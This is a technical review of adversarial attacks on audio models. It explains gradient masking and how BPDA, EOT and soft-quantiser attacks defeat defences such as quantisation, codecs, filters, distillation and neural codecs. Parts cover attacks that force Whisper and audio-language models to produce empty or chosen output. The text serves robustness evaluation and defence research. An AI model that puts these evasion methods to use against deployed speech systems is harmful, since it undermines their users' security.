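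Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of a defence, as opposed to masking that a model learns in training. They describe three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
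- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously in a very long computation.

### A staircase next to a wrong answer

Goodfellow takes an ordinary, undefended network and passes its input through a staircase function:

h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number, and c is the number of steps per unit. With 255 steps, the staircase is close to a straight line, so the network works as before with slightly less precise inputs. But each step is flat, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from gradients at random points, would therefore rate the network as highly robust, although it is as fragile as before. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous but hardly changes the result, because a random point almost never lands on a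 ramp.

A quantiser that rounds each audio sample to the nearest multiple of 0.01 also masks the gradient. Suppose a classifier reads a single sample and answers correctly as long as the rounded value is below 0.018. A sample of 0.0142 rounds to 0.01, so the classifier answers correctly. The gradient is zero there and everywhere else between 0.005 and 0.015. But raising the sample by 0.001, half the common perturbation budget of 0.002, makes it round to 0.02, and the classifier answers incorrectly.

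### Replacing the derivative: BPDA

Let g be a defence that processes the waveform, and let f be the loss of the classifier behind it. The chain rule gives

∇f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · (∇f at the point g(x))

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output sample of g with respect to every input sample. For a quantiser, J is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too. However, a defence has to leave ordinary recordings nearly unchanged, or the classifier would misread them. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can pretend that g returns its input unchanged. The derivative matrix of that function is the identity matrix, which leaves

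∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f at the point g(x)

This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the defence's output, and applies the resulting step to the original input. The technique was already known as the "straight-through estimator".

For example, suppose a classifier receives two samples after the quantiser has rounded them to r₁ and r₂. Its margin is 0.8 − 100r₁ + 50r₂, and the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. The true gradient is zero, so PGD would never change the samples. BPDA gives slopes of −100 and +50, so the attacker raises the first sample and lowers the second in steps of 0.0005.

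| Step | Samples | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142, 0.0263 | 0.01, 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.0147, 0.0258 | 0.01, 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.0152, 0.0253 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.0157, 0.0248 | 0.02, 0.02 | −0.2 |

The first step doesn't change the output, but it moves both samples closer to a rounding boundary. After three steps the classifier is wrong, and neither sample has moved by more than 0.0015.

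Without the quantiser, the same classifier would withstand an attack that used the full budget. Its margin on the unrounded samples starts at 0.695 and falls only to 0.395 when both samples move by 0.002. An attack that left the quantiser out of both the forward and backward passes would therefore appear to fail, so the attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was many times less effective against one image defence and completely ineffective against another.

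These two samples lie near rounding boundaries. If samples are spread evenly between boundaries, a move of 0.002 in a given direction pushes only one in five across, but each of those changes by 0.01, five times the budget. The two effects cancel on average. For the linear model with 16,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, about 3,200 samples would cross a boundary and shift the score by 3,200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.32, the same as without the quantiser. Real speech is harder to attack because it contains many very quiet samples, which the quantiser does protect. A sample within 0.003 of zero still rounds to zero after any change within the budget.

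Codecs also shatter the gradient because they round the values that describe the sound. Carlini and Wagner treated MP3 compression as the identity function in the backward pass and made examples for DeepSpeech that still worked after compression. These examples needed about 15 dB more distortion, or 5.6 times the amplitude. Carlini and Wagner expect most individual steps to be inaccurate, but the errors average out over many steps.

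### When the stand-in is too far from the real operation

BPDA should fail when the stand-in's derivative has little to do with the defence's actual effect. Even a short delay can cause this. Suppose a codec returns the recording 8 samples late, which is half a millisecond at 16 kHz. This is half a cycle at 1 kHz, so the identity stand-in gives a gradient with the wrong sign at that frequency, and each step makes the attack worse. At 2 kHz the delay is a full cycle, so the sign is correct. The attacker can fix the error by shifting the gradient 8 samples earlier.

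In speaker recognition tests, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that BPDA with the identity as a stand-in worked against a quantiser and variable-bit-rate codecs, but not against constant-bit-rate codecs. The L2 distance between recordings before and after each operation was much larger for the constant-rate codecs. They attribute this to a timing mismatch and suggest aligning the two recordings or using a more accurate stand-in.

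However, the distance between recordings is only a rough guide. A defence that makes everything 10% quieter can change a loud recording a lot, but its derivative is 0.9 times the identity, so BPDA would get the sign of every gradient component right. A more direct test is to take a small step along the approximate gradient and check whether the loss tends to rise with the real defence in place.

Some researchers have tried to design defences that make BPDA fail. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, a 2020 paper on image defences, combines a non-differentiable transformation with a random one. Under an attack that used both BPDA and averaging over random draws, the combination kept 58% accuracy, and the attack reached its goal in 7% of cases. Two defences that relied on randomness alone fell below 20% accuracy under the same type of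 attack. The 58% result shows that the attack's gradient was poor, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples within the budget. An attacker could train a network to imitate the transformation and use that network's derivative instead.

If the defence is a neural network, the attacker may not need a stand-in. Joshi and colleagues attacked two such defences, a variational autoencoder and the vocoder Parallel WaveGAN, with both BPDA and the exact gradient. Comparing the results shows how much using a stand-in weakens the attack.

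### Averaging over random defences: EOT

A defence can add fresh random noise to each recording before classifying it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also designed a random defence that works on the features. It groups similar frames with k-means clustering and replaces each group with its average, and one version keeps only a fifth as many frames. K-means starts from randomly chosen frames, so the groups can differ between runs. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw learns how to fool a version of the model that the defender will probably never use again.

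The attacker cannot know the next draw but can aim for a high loss on average. Let t be the defence's random transformation. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇ E[loss(t(x))] = E[∇ loss(t(x))] ≈ (1/R) · Σ ∇ loss(t_i(x)), summed over R draws

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that attackers also use to make examples work in many rooms.

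The error shrinks with the square root of R. If the average derivative for one sample is 1 and individual draws have a standard deviation of 5, the average of R independent draws has a typical error of 5/√R. The last column assumes the draws are normally distributed.

| Draws per step | Typical error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 74% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 84% |
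| 100 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 400 | 0.25 | over 99.99% |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so 100 draws are almost as good as the exact average here. Taking many steps also cancels some of the noise, even with few draws per step.

EOT needs only a sample of the possible draws. One second of speech has about 100 frames, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 of them as starting points for the clustering. In tests on adversarially trained models, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that using more than about 275 draws made little difference against clustering, and that 50 were enough against added noise. With 275 draws, a 100-step attack needs 27,500 gradient computations instead of 100. Chen, Zhao and colleagues count this as a benefit of the defence. Athalye and colleagues disagree in principle, because a model does not become more robust when an attack merely takes longer to compute.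 For an attacker with a copy of the model, the extra computation mostly means a longer wait, but a black-box attacker may have to pay for every additional query.

If a defence adds noise and then rounds, averaging the gradients over many draws does not help, because the gradient of every draw is zero. The defence's average output is a nearly smooth function of the input, but the formula above cannot recover its slope, because the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives only if the function has no jumps. Attackers therefore combine the two methods, using BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise. Score-based estimates such as FAKEBOB's can measure the slope without a stand-in, because they compare outputs at different points.

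EOT also doesn't remove the noise from the recording that the model classifies. Carlini and Wagner used it for their noise-resistant examples, which still needed the extra 10 dB of distortion, or 3.2 times the amplitude. The noise itself probably makes most of this increase necessary, although a better attack might need less. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for this test or for the one with MP3.

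When an attack ignores the randomness, its results combine this real effect with the effect of masking. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) warns that such tests tend to exaggerate a defence's accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues similarly criticise Joshi and colleagues, who used BPDA, for not dealing properly with the randomness of added noise.

### Long computations and changes of variables

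Some defences clean a recording by running a network repeatedly. Wu and colleagues do this for speech commands with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the derivative of each step. If every step multiplied it by 0.9, the gradient would shrink to 0.000027 times its original size after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps the factor would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a factor of 1.1, the gradient would grow 14,000-fold in 100 steps and exceed the 32-bit range before step 1,000.

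PGD discards the gradient's size, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself. The attacker only has to keep it from becoming zero or infinite, for example by rescaling it after each step or by using 64-bit numbers. If storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, the attacker can store some and recompute the others. A single operation can also cause the problem. Athalye and colleagues found that one randomised image defence made gradients explode by dividing by numbers close to zero, and they had to fix this before their attack worked.

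A change of variables avoids differentiating the cleaning process. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaner g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then adjusts z using only the gradient of f(h(z)). Suppose a cleaner removes everything above 4 kHz through hundreds of small corrections. The attacker can build the recording as a sum of tones below 4 kHz and adjust only their strengths and phases, which leaves the cleaner nothing to remove. This works only if some sound of this kind lies within the budget of the original recording, and none does if the original has strong frequencies above 4 kHz.

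Cleaners are often imperfect, which can hinder the attacker. Defense-GAN searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce and replaces the input with it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The actual search was too inaccurate to find them again, so the attack failed. A separate attack with BPDA succeeded 45% of the time.

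Gradients can also flow badly through a network that nobody designed as a defence. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested four models that remove background noise from speech, and all of them produced unintelligible output after changes to the input that were hidden by auditory masking. The paper concludes that gradient flow mattered more to robustness than model size or input features. A denoiser may therefore look hard to attack because its gradients are poor.

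### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on nine image defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The techniques broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Source of masking | Main attack | Accuracy left |
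|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Discrete input | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rounding, compression, random changes | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered gradients | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of neurons | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random changes | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long cleaning process | BPDA | 9% |
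| Defense-GAN | Long cleaning process | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | Iterative attack | 15% |

The image collections and budgets differ, so the percentages don't rank the defences.

Several of the original evaluations used weak attacks. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used an attack with only one gradient step. The paper on random resizing and padding described an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) needed only a sample of them. This attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when it counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times.

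Gradient masking can also weaken a defence that works, as it did with thermometer encoding. This method turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and its developers combined it with adversarial training. Under their own attack, the model kept 80% accuracy. BPDA, using a set of ramps instead of the identity to approximate the encoding, reduced that to 30%. This is lower than adversarial training achieved alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one.

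None of the nine defences was for audio, and the case study describes research as of early 2018. The techniques carry over directly to audio because they depend on the chain rule, not on what the input represents.

### Masking that a model learns

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking unintentionally. It trains a model on adversarial examples made against the model itself, and FGSM is the method that makes them with the least computation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a model can achieve a low training loss either by becoming robust to all changes within the budget or by having a loss that curves so sharply near the training inputs that FGSM finds only harmless changes. The loss of the two-sample classifier from the comparison of FGSM and PGD curves in this way. It is 0.02 at the point FGSM chooses and 5.01 at another point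 within the same budget.

Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in Inception v3, an image classifier. On the normally trained version, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. After single-step adversarial training, the single-step attack reached only 7%. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished, but it was a poor indicator of where the loss was high.

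An attacker can take a small random step to escape the curved region before computing the gradient, or use another model's gradient. A single-step attack using the defended model's own gradient caused errors on 26.6% of images. Perturbations computed on an undefended model, Inception v4, caused errors on 36.3%.

The training budget can determine whether the protection is real. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded 10.12% of the time with the model's own gradients and 38.54% with a substitute's. After training with a budget of 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the substitute gave little advantage.

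Masking can appear abruptly during single-step adversarial training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) recorded a run in which accuracy against FGSM jumped around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that single-step training can succeed if the starting point and step size are chosen carefully. It also recommends testing a few training examples with PGD so that training can stop before a collapse. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) instead adds penalties to the training loss to discourage masking.

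Results from speaker recognition fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that FGSM training protected a model less than a smoothness penalty did, and even the penalty failed against 100-step PGD. Training on ten-step PGD raised accuracy under the 100-step attack from 0% to 43%. Learned masking could explain why FGSM training did so badly, but it could also be that FGSM training is just a weak defense.

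*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) checked for masking and found the pattern expected without it: white-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones, and PGD did more than FGSM. *Defensive Tensorization* (2021) reports results on speech commands only against FGSM, with budgets from 0.008 to 0.063. A model can resist FGSM and still fail against PGD, so those results cannot establish robustness.

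### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation masks the gradient at the output. A classifier normally turns its raw scores Z into probabilities with the softmax function, and distillation adds a temperature T:

p_i = exp(Z_i / T) / Σ exp(Z_j / T)

The defender trains a teacher network at a high temperature, then trains a student at the same temperature to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The student runs at a temperature of 1 when deployed. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), distillation at a temperature of 100 originally reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour images.

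A two-label example shows why the gradient disappears. To give the correct label a probability of 99% at a temperature of 100, the student must score it about 460 higher than the other label, because ln(99) is about 4.6. At a temperature of 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that difference is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

The attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100 again, as *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) describes. The slope with respect to the rescaled margin is then 0.01. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so an example that fools the rescaled model also fools the deployed one. The Carlini-Wagner loss, designed partly to defeat distillation, avoids the problem by using raw scores. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*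 (2019) later reported that simpler, older attacks could defeat distillation too. Papernot and colleagues had already defeated it with a substitute model at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a version less prone to masking, but doesn't prove that it is robust.

In 2021, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reported no known audio research that used gradient masking or distillation as a defence. It suggested reducing the cost of training before adopting either. By then, both had already failed to protect image classifiers, for reasons unrelated to cost.

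Audio researchers have since studied masking mostly as a source of error in testing other defences. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) applied its checks for faulty gradient attacks to a network that recognises four spoken words, and 200 steps of PGD reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to test 22 audio transformations but did not test distillation. A distilled audio classifier would probably fail the same way as a distilled image classifier, because the temperature affects only the output scores.

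## Do quantisation, filtering and compression hold against an attacker who expects them?

Quantisation, filtering and compression slightly change every incoming recording and don't require retraining the model. An adversarial perturbation is small and fits one model closely, so such a change might destroy it. These transformations often work against an attacker who doesn't know about them, though several fail even then. Most of the protection disappears when the attacker includes the transformation in the attack.

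Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on their test platform, SpeakerGuard. They defended an i-vector speaker model with 22 transformations, 14 applied to the waveform and eight to the features. They attacked it with four white-box methods (FGSM, PGD and two versions of Carlini-Wagner) and three black-box ones (FAKEBOB, SirenAttack and Kenansville), using 1,000 test recordings of ten speakers.

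### What each transformation does to the sound

The table lists the 14 waveform transformations with the settings used in the tests.

| Transformation | Effect | Setting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounds each sample to a multiple of a fixed step | 512 integer steps (0.016) | Zero almost everywhere |
| Added noise | Adds fresh random noise | SNR of 16 dB | Varies with each draw |
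| Average smoothing | Replaces each sample with a local mean | 17 samples | Exact |
| Median smoothing | Replaces each sample with a local median | 7 samples | Exact |
| Down-sampling | Lowers the sampling rate, then restores it | 45% of the original rate | Exact |
| Low-pass filter | Removes high frequencies | Keeps up to 4,000 Hz | Exact |
| Band-pass filter | Removes low and high frequencies | Keeps 300 to 4,000 Hz | Exact |
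| Constant-rate codecs | Compress to a fixed number of bits per second | Opus 8, Speex 11, AMR 6.6, AAC 15, MP3 24 kbit/s | None without a stand-in |
| Variable-rate codecs | Compress to a fixed quality | AAC quality 1, MP3 quality 4 | None without a stand-in |

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16 kHz takes 256 kbit/s, so the constant-rate codecs keep only about 3% to 9% of the data. A variable-rate codec uses more bits on passages that are hard to compress.

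Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose each setting by balancing accuracy on unaltered recordings against accuracy under FGSM, the weakest of their attacks. The resulting quantiser is coarse and sets every sample within 256 integer steps of zero to zero, a distance about four times the attack budget of 0.002. The added noise has about four times the amplitude of an FGSM perturbation.

### When the attacker ignores the transformation

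In the first round of tests, the attacker computed every example on the bare model. The table gives the accuracy after the transformation.

| Transformation | No attack | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantisation | 86.8% | 86.8% | 49.9% | 61.2% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
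| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 77.1% | 26.9% | 21.3% |
| Down-sampling | 91.8% | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 84.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Band-pass filter | 91.0% | 79.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 7.2% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 94.8% | 24.6% | 6.4% |
| AAC, constant rate | 92.7% | 83.6% | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| MP3, constant rate | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
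| AAC, variable rate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable rate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% |

Every transformation does well in the κ = 0 column because those examples barely cross the decision boundary and almost any change to the recording undoes them. With a larger confidence margin, the same attack defeats most of the filters completely, even though the attacker still knows nothing about them.

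The contrast is clearest for average smoothing, with 96.8% in one column and 0% in the next. A fixed filter multiplies everything in a narrow frequency band by roughly the same number, so the ratio of speech to perturbation there stays about the same. The logarithm turns that multiplication into an added constant, which this model removes by subtracting each feature's average over the recording, so smoothing probably changes very little of what the model receives. The other filters remove whole bands, but the perturbation in the remaining bands is enough for the attack to succeed.

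Running an attack that doesn't account for the defence for longer can make the defence look better. Going from 10 to 100 PGD steps raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2% with quantisation and from 7.2% to 21.8% with Speex, even though the extra steps made the examples stronger against the undefended model. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to details of the undefended model that the transformation then changes.

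### When the attacker expects it

In the second round, the white-box attacks used exact gradients for the smoothing methods and filters, BPDA for quantisation and codecs, and EOT for added noise. The black-box attacks sent their queries through the transformation. Quantisation became less effective against both kinds of attack. White-box attacks also got around the added noise by using EOT or a larger confidence margin. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not run adaptive PGD against the filters, average smoothing or down-sampling, because ordinary PGD had already defeated them.

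The next table compares accuracy for some of the black-box attacks.

| Transformation | Attack and budget | Attacker unaware | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC, constant rate | FAKEBOB, 0.002 | 76.4% | 23.1% |
| MP3, constant rate | FAKEBOB, 0.002 | 71.1% | 54.2% |
| Average smoothing | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 42.9% | 0% |
| Down-sampling | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 58.0% | 42.0% |
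| Band-pass filter | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 48.0% | 16.3% |

Adapting SirenAttack to these four transformations helped only at the larger budget. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement at 0.002 to the budget being too small for the attack's particle search.

Wu and colleagues tested the two smoothing methods, down-sampling and the two filters on a network that recognises spoken digits. They ran PGD through each transformation for 100 steps, with an L-infinity budget of 0.002 or an L2 budget of 0.253. Accuracy fell to 1% under the L-infinity budget and 0% under the L2 budget for all five transformations, the same as with no defence. FAKEBOB left accuracy between 16% and 24%, compared with 21% on the undefended network. On this task, filtering and smoothing gave no measurable protection, even against an attacker without gradients.

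### Filters and mu-law compression on Whisper

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about low-pass filters, but its attacker was unaware of them. The attack put a 0.64-second sound before each recording to make the smallest English version of Whisper return an empty transcript. The sound's amplitude stayed within 0.005 of zero. Without a defence, the attack worked on every recording.

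Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store samples in 8 bits, made no difference. It applies this function before rounding:

F(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

The function is steep near zero, so quiet samples are rounded in finer steps than loud ones. With 256 levels, neighbouring levels are about 0.0002 apart near zero, 0.0004 apart at 0.005 and 0.0045 apart at 0.1. The attack sound plays before the speech begins, in the range where rounding is finest. Rounding would distort a perturbation underneath loud speech more.

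The low-pass filter did reduce the attack's effect. The share of empty transcripts fell to 35% with a cut-off of 7,000 Hz, but was 55% at 5,000 Hz and 99.5% at 7,500 Hz. If the attack simply depended on high frequencies, the 5,000 Hz filter should have worked at least as well as the 7,000 Hz one, because it removes more of the sound. The pattern may be specific to the one sound tested, and Wong and Shen ran most of their experiments only once. They suggest that a well-chosen filter could be a robust defence against gradient attacks. The results for speakers and digits make that unlikely, because an attacker can compute the exact gradient through the filter and train a new sound.

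### Why constant-rate codecs seemed to hold

Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that BPDA, with the identity function replacing the codec in the backward pass, reduced accuracy under a low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack by 70.1 percentage points for variable-rate AAC and 59.8 for variable-rate MP3. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by no more than 4.1 dB.

Against the constant-rate codecs, BPDA did not improve FGSM or PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget, still succeeded often, but with much louder perturbations, as its SNR dropped from 53.0 dB to 32.7 dB for AAC and 34.7 dB for MP3. The likely cause is the timing mismatch, which makes the identity function a poor approximation of these codecs. The type of bit rate may not be the only difference that matters, because the constant-rate settings also lowered accuracy more on unaltered recordings and probably compressed the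 sound harder.

A failed BPDA attack is evidence of robustness only if no other attack works within the same budget. Simpler attacks did work, so the fault was in the BPDA attack. Ten PGD steps that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 2.8% with constant-rate AAC and 0% with constant-rate MP3. An attacker who knows about the codec can still use those examples, so these figures are upper bounds on the codecs' robust accuracy. By the same argument, the upper bounds are 17.4% for Opus, 7.2% for Speex and 6.4% for AMR.

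Results from FAKEBOB support this reading because the attack estimates the gradient from scores and needs no stand-in. Under this attack, accuracy was 23.1% with constant-rate AAC, close to the 19.8% with no defence. The codec had not removed the adversarial examples, and an attacker could find them without access to gradients. The evidence is weaker for constant-rate MP3, where accuracy stayed at 54.2%.

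The loudness of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations supports the same conclusion. The examples for AAC had an SNR of 32.7 dB, about the same as the 32.8 dB for the examples that ten-step PGD made on the bare model. The comparison isn't exact, because Carlini-Wagner does not limit how much each sample can change.

Compression can still make an attack more audible. Carlini and Wagner needed an extra 15 dB of distortion for their attack to survive MP3 compression. That increase would put the distortion in their average DeepSpeech example only about 16 dB below the original audio, which is easy to hear. They treated MP3 compression as the identity function when computing gradients, so a better attack might need less distortion.

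### Why random noise hinders query attacks

Query attacks can show that a stand-in gradient is poor, but they work less well against random defences. FAKEBOB, SirenAttack and Kenansville remained weak against the random feature transformation, and FAKEBOB and SirenAttack also remained weak against added noise.

FAKEBOB compares the scores of two recordings that differ only by small random changes with an amplitude of 0.001. The defence in SpeakerGuard adds fresh noise to every query, with an amplitude of roughly 0.0085. In a linear model, this noise would typically change the difference between the two scores by √2 × 0.0085 / (2 × 0.001), or about six times the difference FAKEBOB measures. To reduce the noise to the size of that difference, the attacker would have to average the scores from about 36 repeats of each query. A step that normally takes 50 queries would then take 1,800.

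A white-box attacker has a much easier task. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every draw of the noise, so the attacker only has to compute it once. In real networks, the gradient varies with the noise, so the attacker has to average it over some draws, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does.

Because of randomness, SirenAttack may keep a particle after one lucky score and then pull the rest of the swarm towards it. Kenansville halves its search range after each answer, so one misleading answer can make it search the wrong half. However, Kenansville's distortion was large enough to overcome the added noise.

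Variable-rate codecs also made query attacks less effective, because a small change in the sound can change how the codec allocates bits and make the scores jump. FAKEBOB did worse when it queried through these codecs than when it ignored them, so an attacker would do better to ignore them. That approach left the model with only 34.6% accuracy with AAC and 32.0% with MP3.

Added noise can be useful for a service that keeps its weights secret and limits queries. At 500 queries a day, one averaged FAKEBOB step would take almost four days. The extra queries don't hinder an attacker who has the weights or can make transferable examples on a similar model.

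### Neural codecs as a defence

A neural codec uses a trained encoder and decoder with a quantiser between them. The quantiser replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector from a stored list, called a codebook. It then does the same for the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. Using fewer codebooks compresses the sound more.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the neural codec EnCodec stopped almost every attack on an audio-language model, but the attacks did not take the codec into account. The paper warns that an attacker who knew about such a defence could adapt to it.

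Prescott and colleagues tested Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 against attackers who knew about the compression and attackers who did not. They compared three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) with MP3 and Opus. The table gives Whisper's word error rate, which can exceed 100% if the transcript contains many extra words. The adaptive attack combined EOT with BPDA, which treated the compression step as the identity function when computing gradients.

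| Defence | Unaware PGD, ε = 0.001 | BPDA and EOT, ε = 0.005 | BPDA and EOT, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 7.10% | 24.66% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 7.03% | 16.09% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 7.04% | 23.15% |

On these figures, the neural codecs look far better than MP3 and Opus, but an attacker who knew about the neural codec and had five times the budget caused fewer errors than one who ignored it. The adaptive tests used half as many recordings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that appears with all three codecs. The loss also rose only slightly during the adaptive attack, which suggests that the gradient was poor.

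Prescott and colleagues therefore built a differentiable version of the quantiser for the attack's gradient. Instead of choosing the nearest vector, it takes a weighted average of all the vectors in the codebook. If r is the quantiser's input and e_j is a stored vector, the weight of e_j is

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ exp(−‖r − e_i‖² / τ), summed over all stored vectors i

As the temperature τ falls, the nearest vector gets almost all the weight. Suppose a codebook contains only 0 and 1, and the input is 0.4. The real quantiser returns 0, with a slope of zero. The soft version returns 0.45 with a slope of 0.50 when τ is 1, and 0.12 with a slope of 2.1 when τ is 0.1. The attacker can tell from the positive slope that a larger input would move the output towards 1. The attack lowered τ from about 1 to 0.1 as it ran, and the final test always used the real codec.

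This attack caused substantially more errors than BPDA when the codecs used a small or medium number of codebooks. A medium number had seemed best under unaware PGD, but most of that advantage disappeared under the new attack. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for all the codecs, so tuning it for each codec might make the attack stronger. The new attack also differentiates through the encoder and decoder, whereas BPDA replaced the entire codec with the identity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the soft quantiser.

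*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* also used the identity as a stand-in for Opus, but moved the perturbation from the waveform to EnCodec's internal representation. It compared this attack with a waveform attack that also took Opus into account and had the same SNR. On the open model Qwen2-Audio, the EnCodec attack produced the chosen output in 80% to 88% of cases after Opus compression at 64 to 192 kbit/s, while the waveform attack never exceeded 26%. The EnCodec attack also survived MP3 in 74% to 90% of cases, although its optimisation had not included MP3.

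The paper attributes the difference to the low frequencies of the EnCodec perturbations, which Opus preserves better. At 16 kbit/s, the cosine similarity between the perturbation before and after Opus was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and 0.3 above 4 kHz (1 means the same direction). The identity function therefore also approximates Opus better at low frequencies, so part of the advantage may come from a more accurate gradient.

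These examples had an SNR of about 5.8 dB, so the perturbations were far louder than a budget of 0.002 normally allows. They show that compression does not stop a loud attack, but not whether a quiet one would survive. With AAC, success rates on the same banking task were 2% on Qwen2-Audio and 54% to 66% on Qwen2.5-Omni. Neither this study nor that of Prescott and colleagues used a time-aligned stand-in for constant-rate AAC, which would most directly test why BPDA failed on the speaker model.

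## Do detectors and hearing-based filtering hold against an attacker who expects them?

A transformation such as mild compression or filtering can reveal an attack even when it fails to restore the right answer. It rarely changes a recogniser's transcript of ordinary speech, but it often changes the transcript of an adversarial example. A defender can transcribe each recording with and without the transformation and reject it if the two transcripts differ. Hearing-based filtering instead removes sounds that people can't hear, so that an attack has to be audible to work. Most tests of both ideas used speech recognisers.

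### WaveGuard and its adaptive attack

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, reject a recording x if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

Here g is the transformation, C(x) is the transcript of x and t is a threshold. The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "open the door" into "open the drawer" takes four edits, and the longer phrase has 15 characters, so the CER is 0.27. One of WaveGuard's thresholds is 0.33, so that detector would accept an attacker's recording even though its two transcripts differ.

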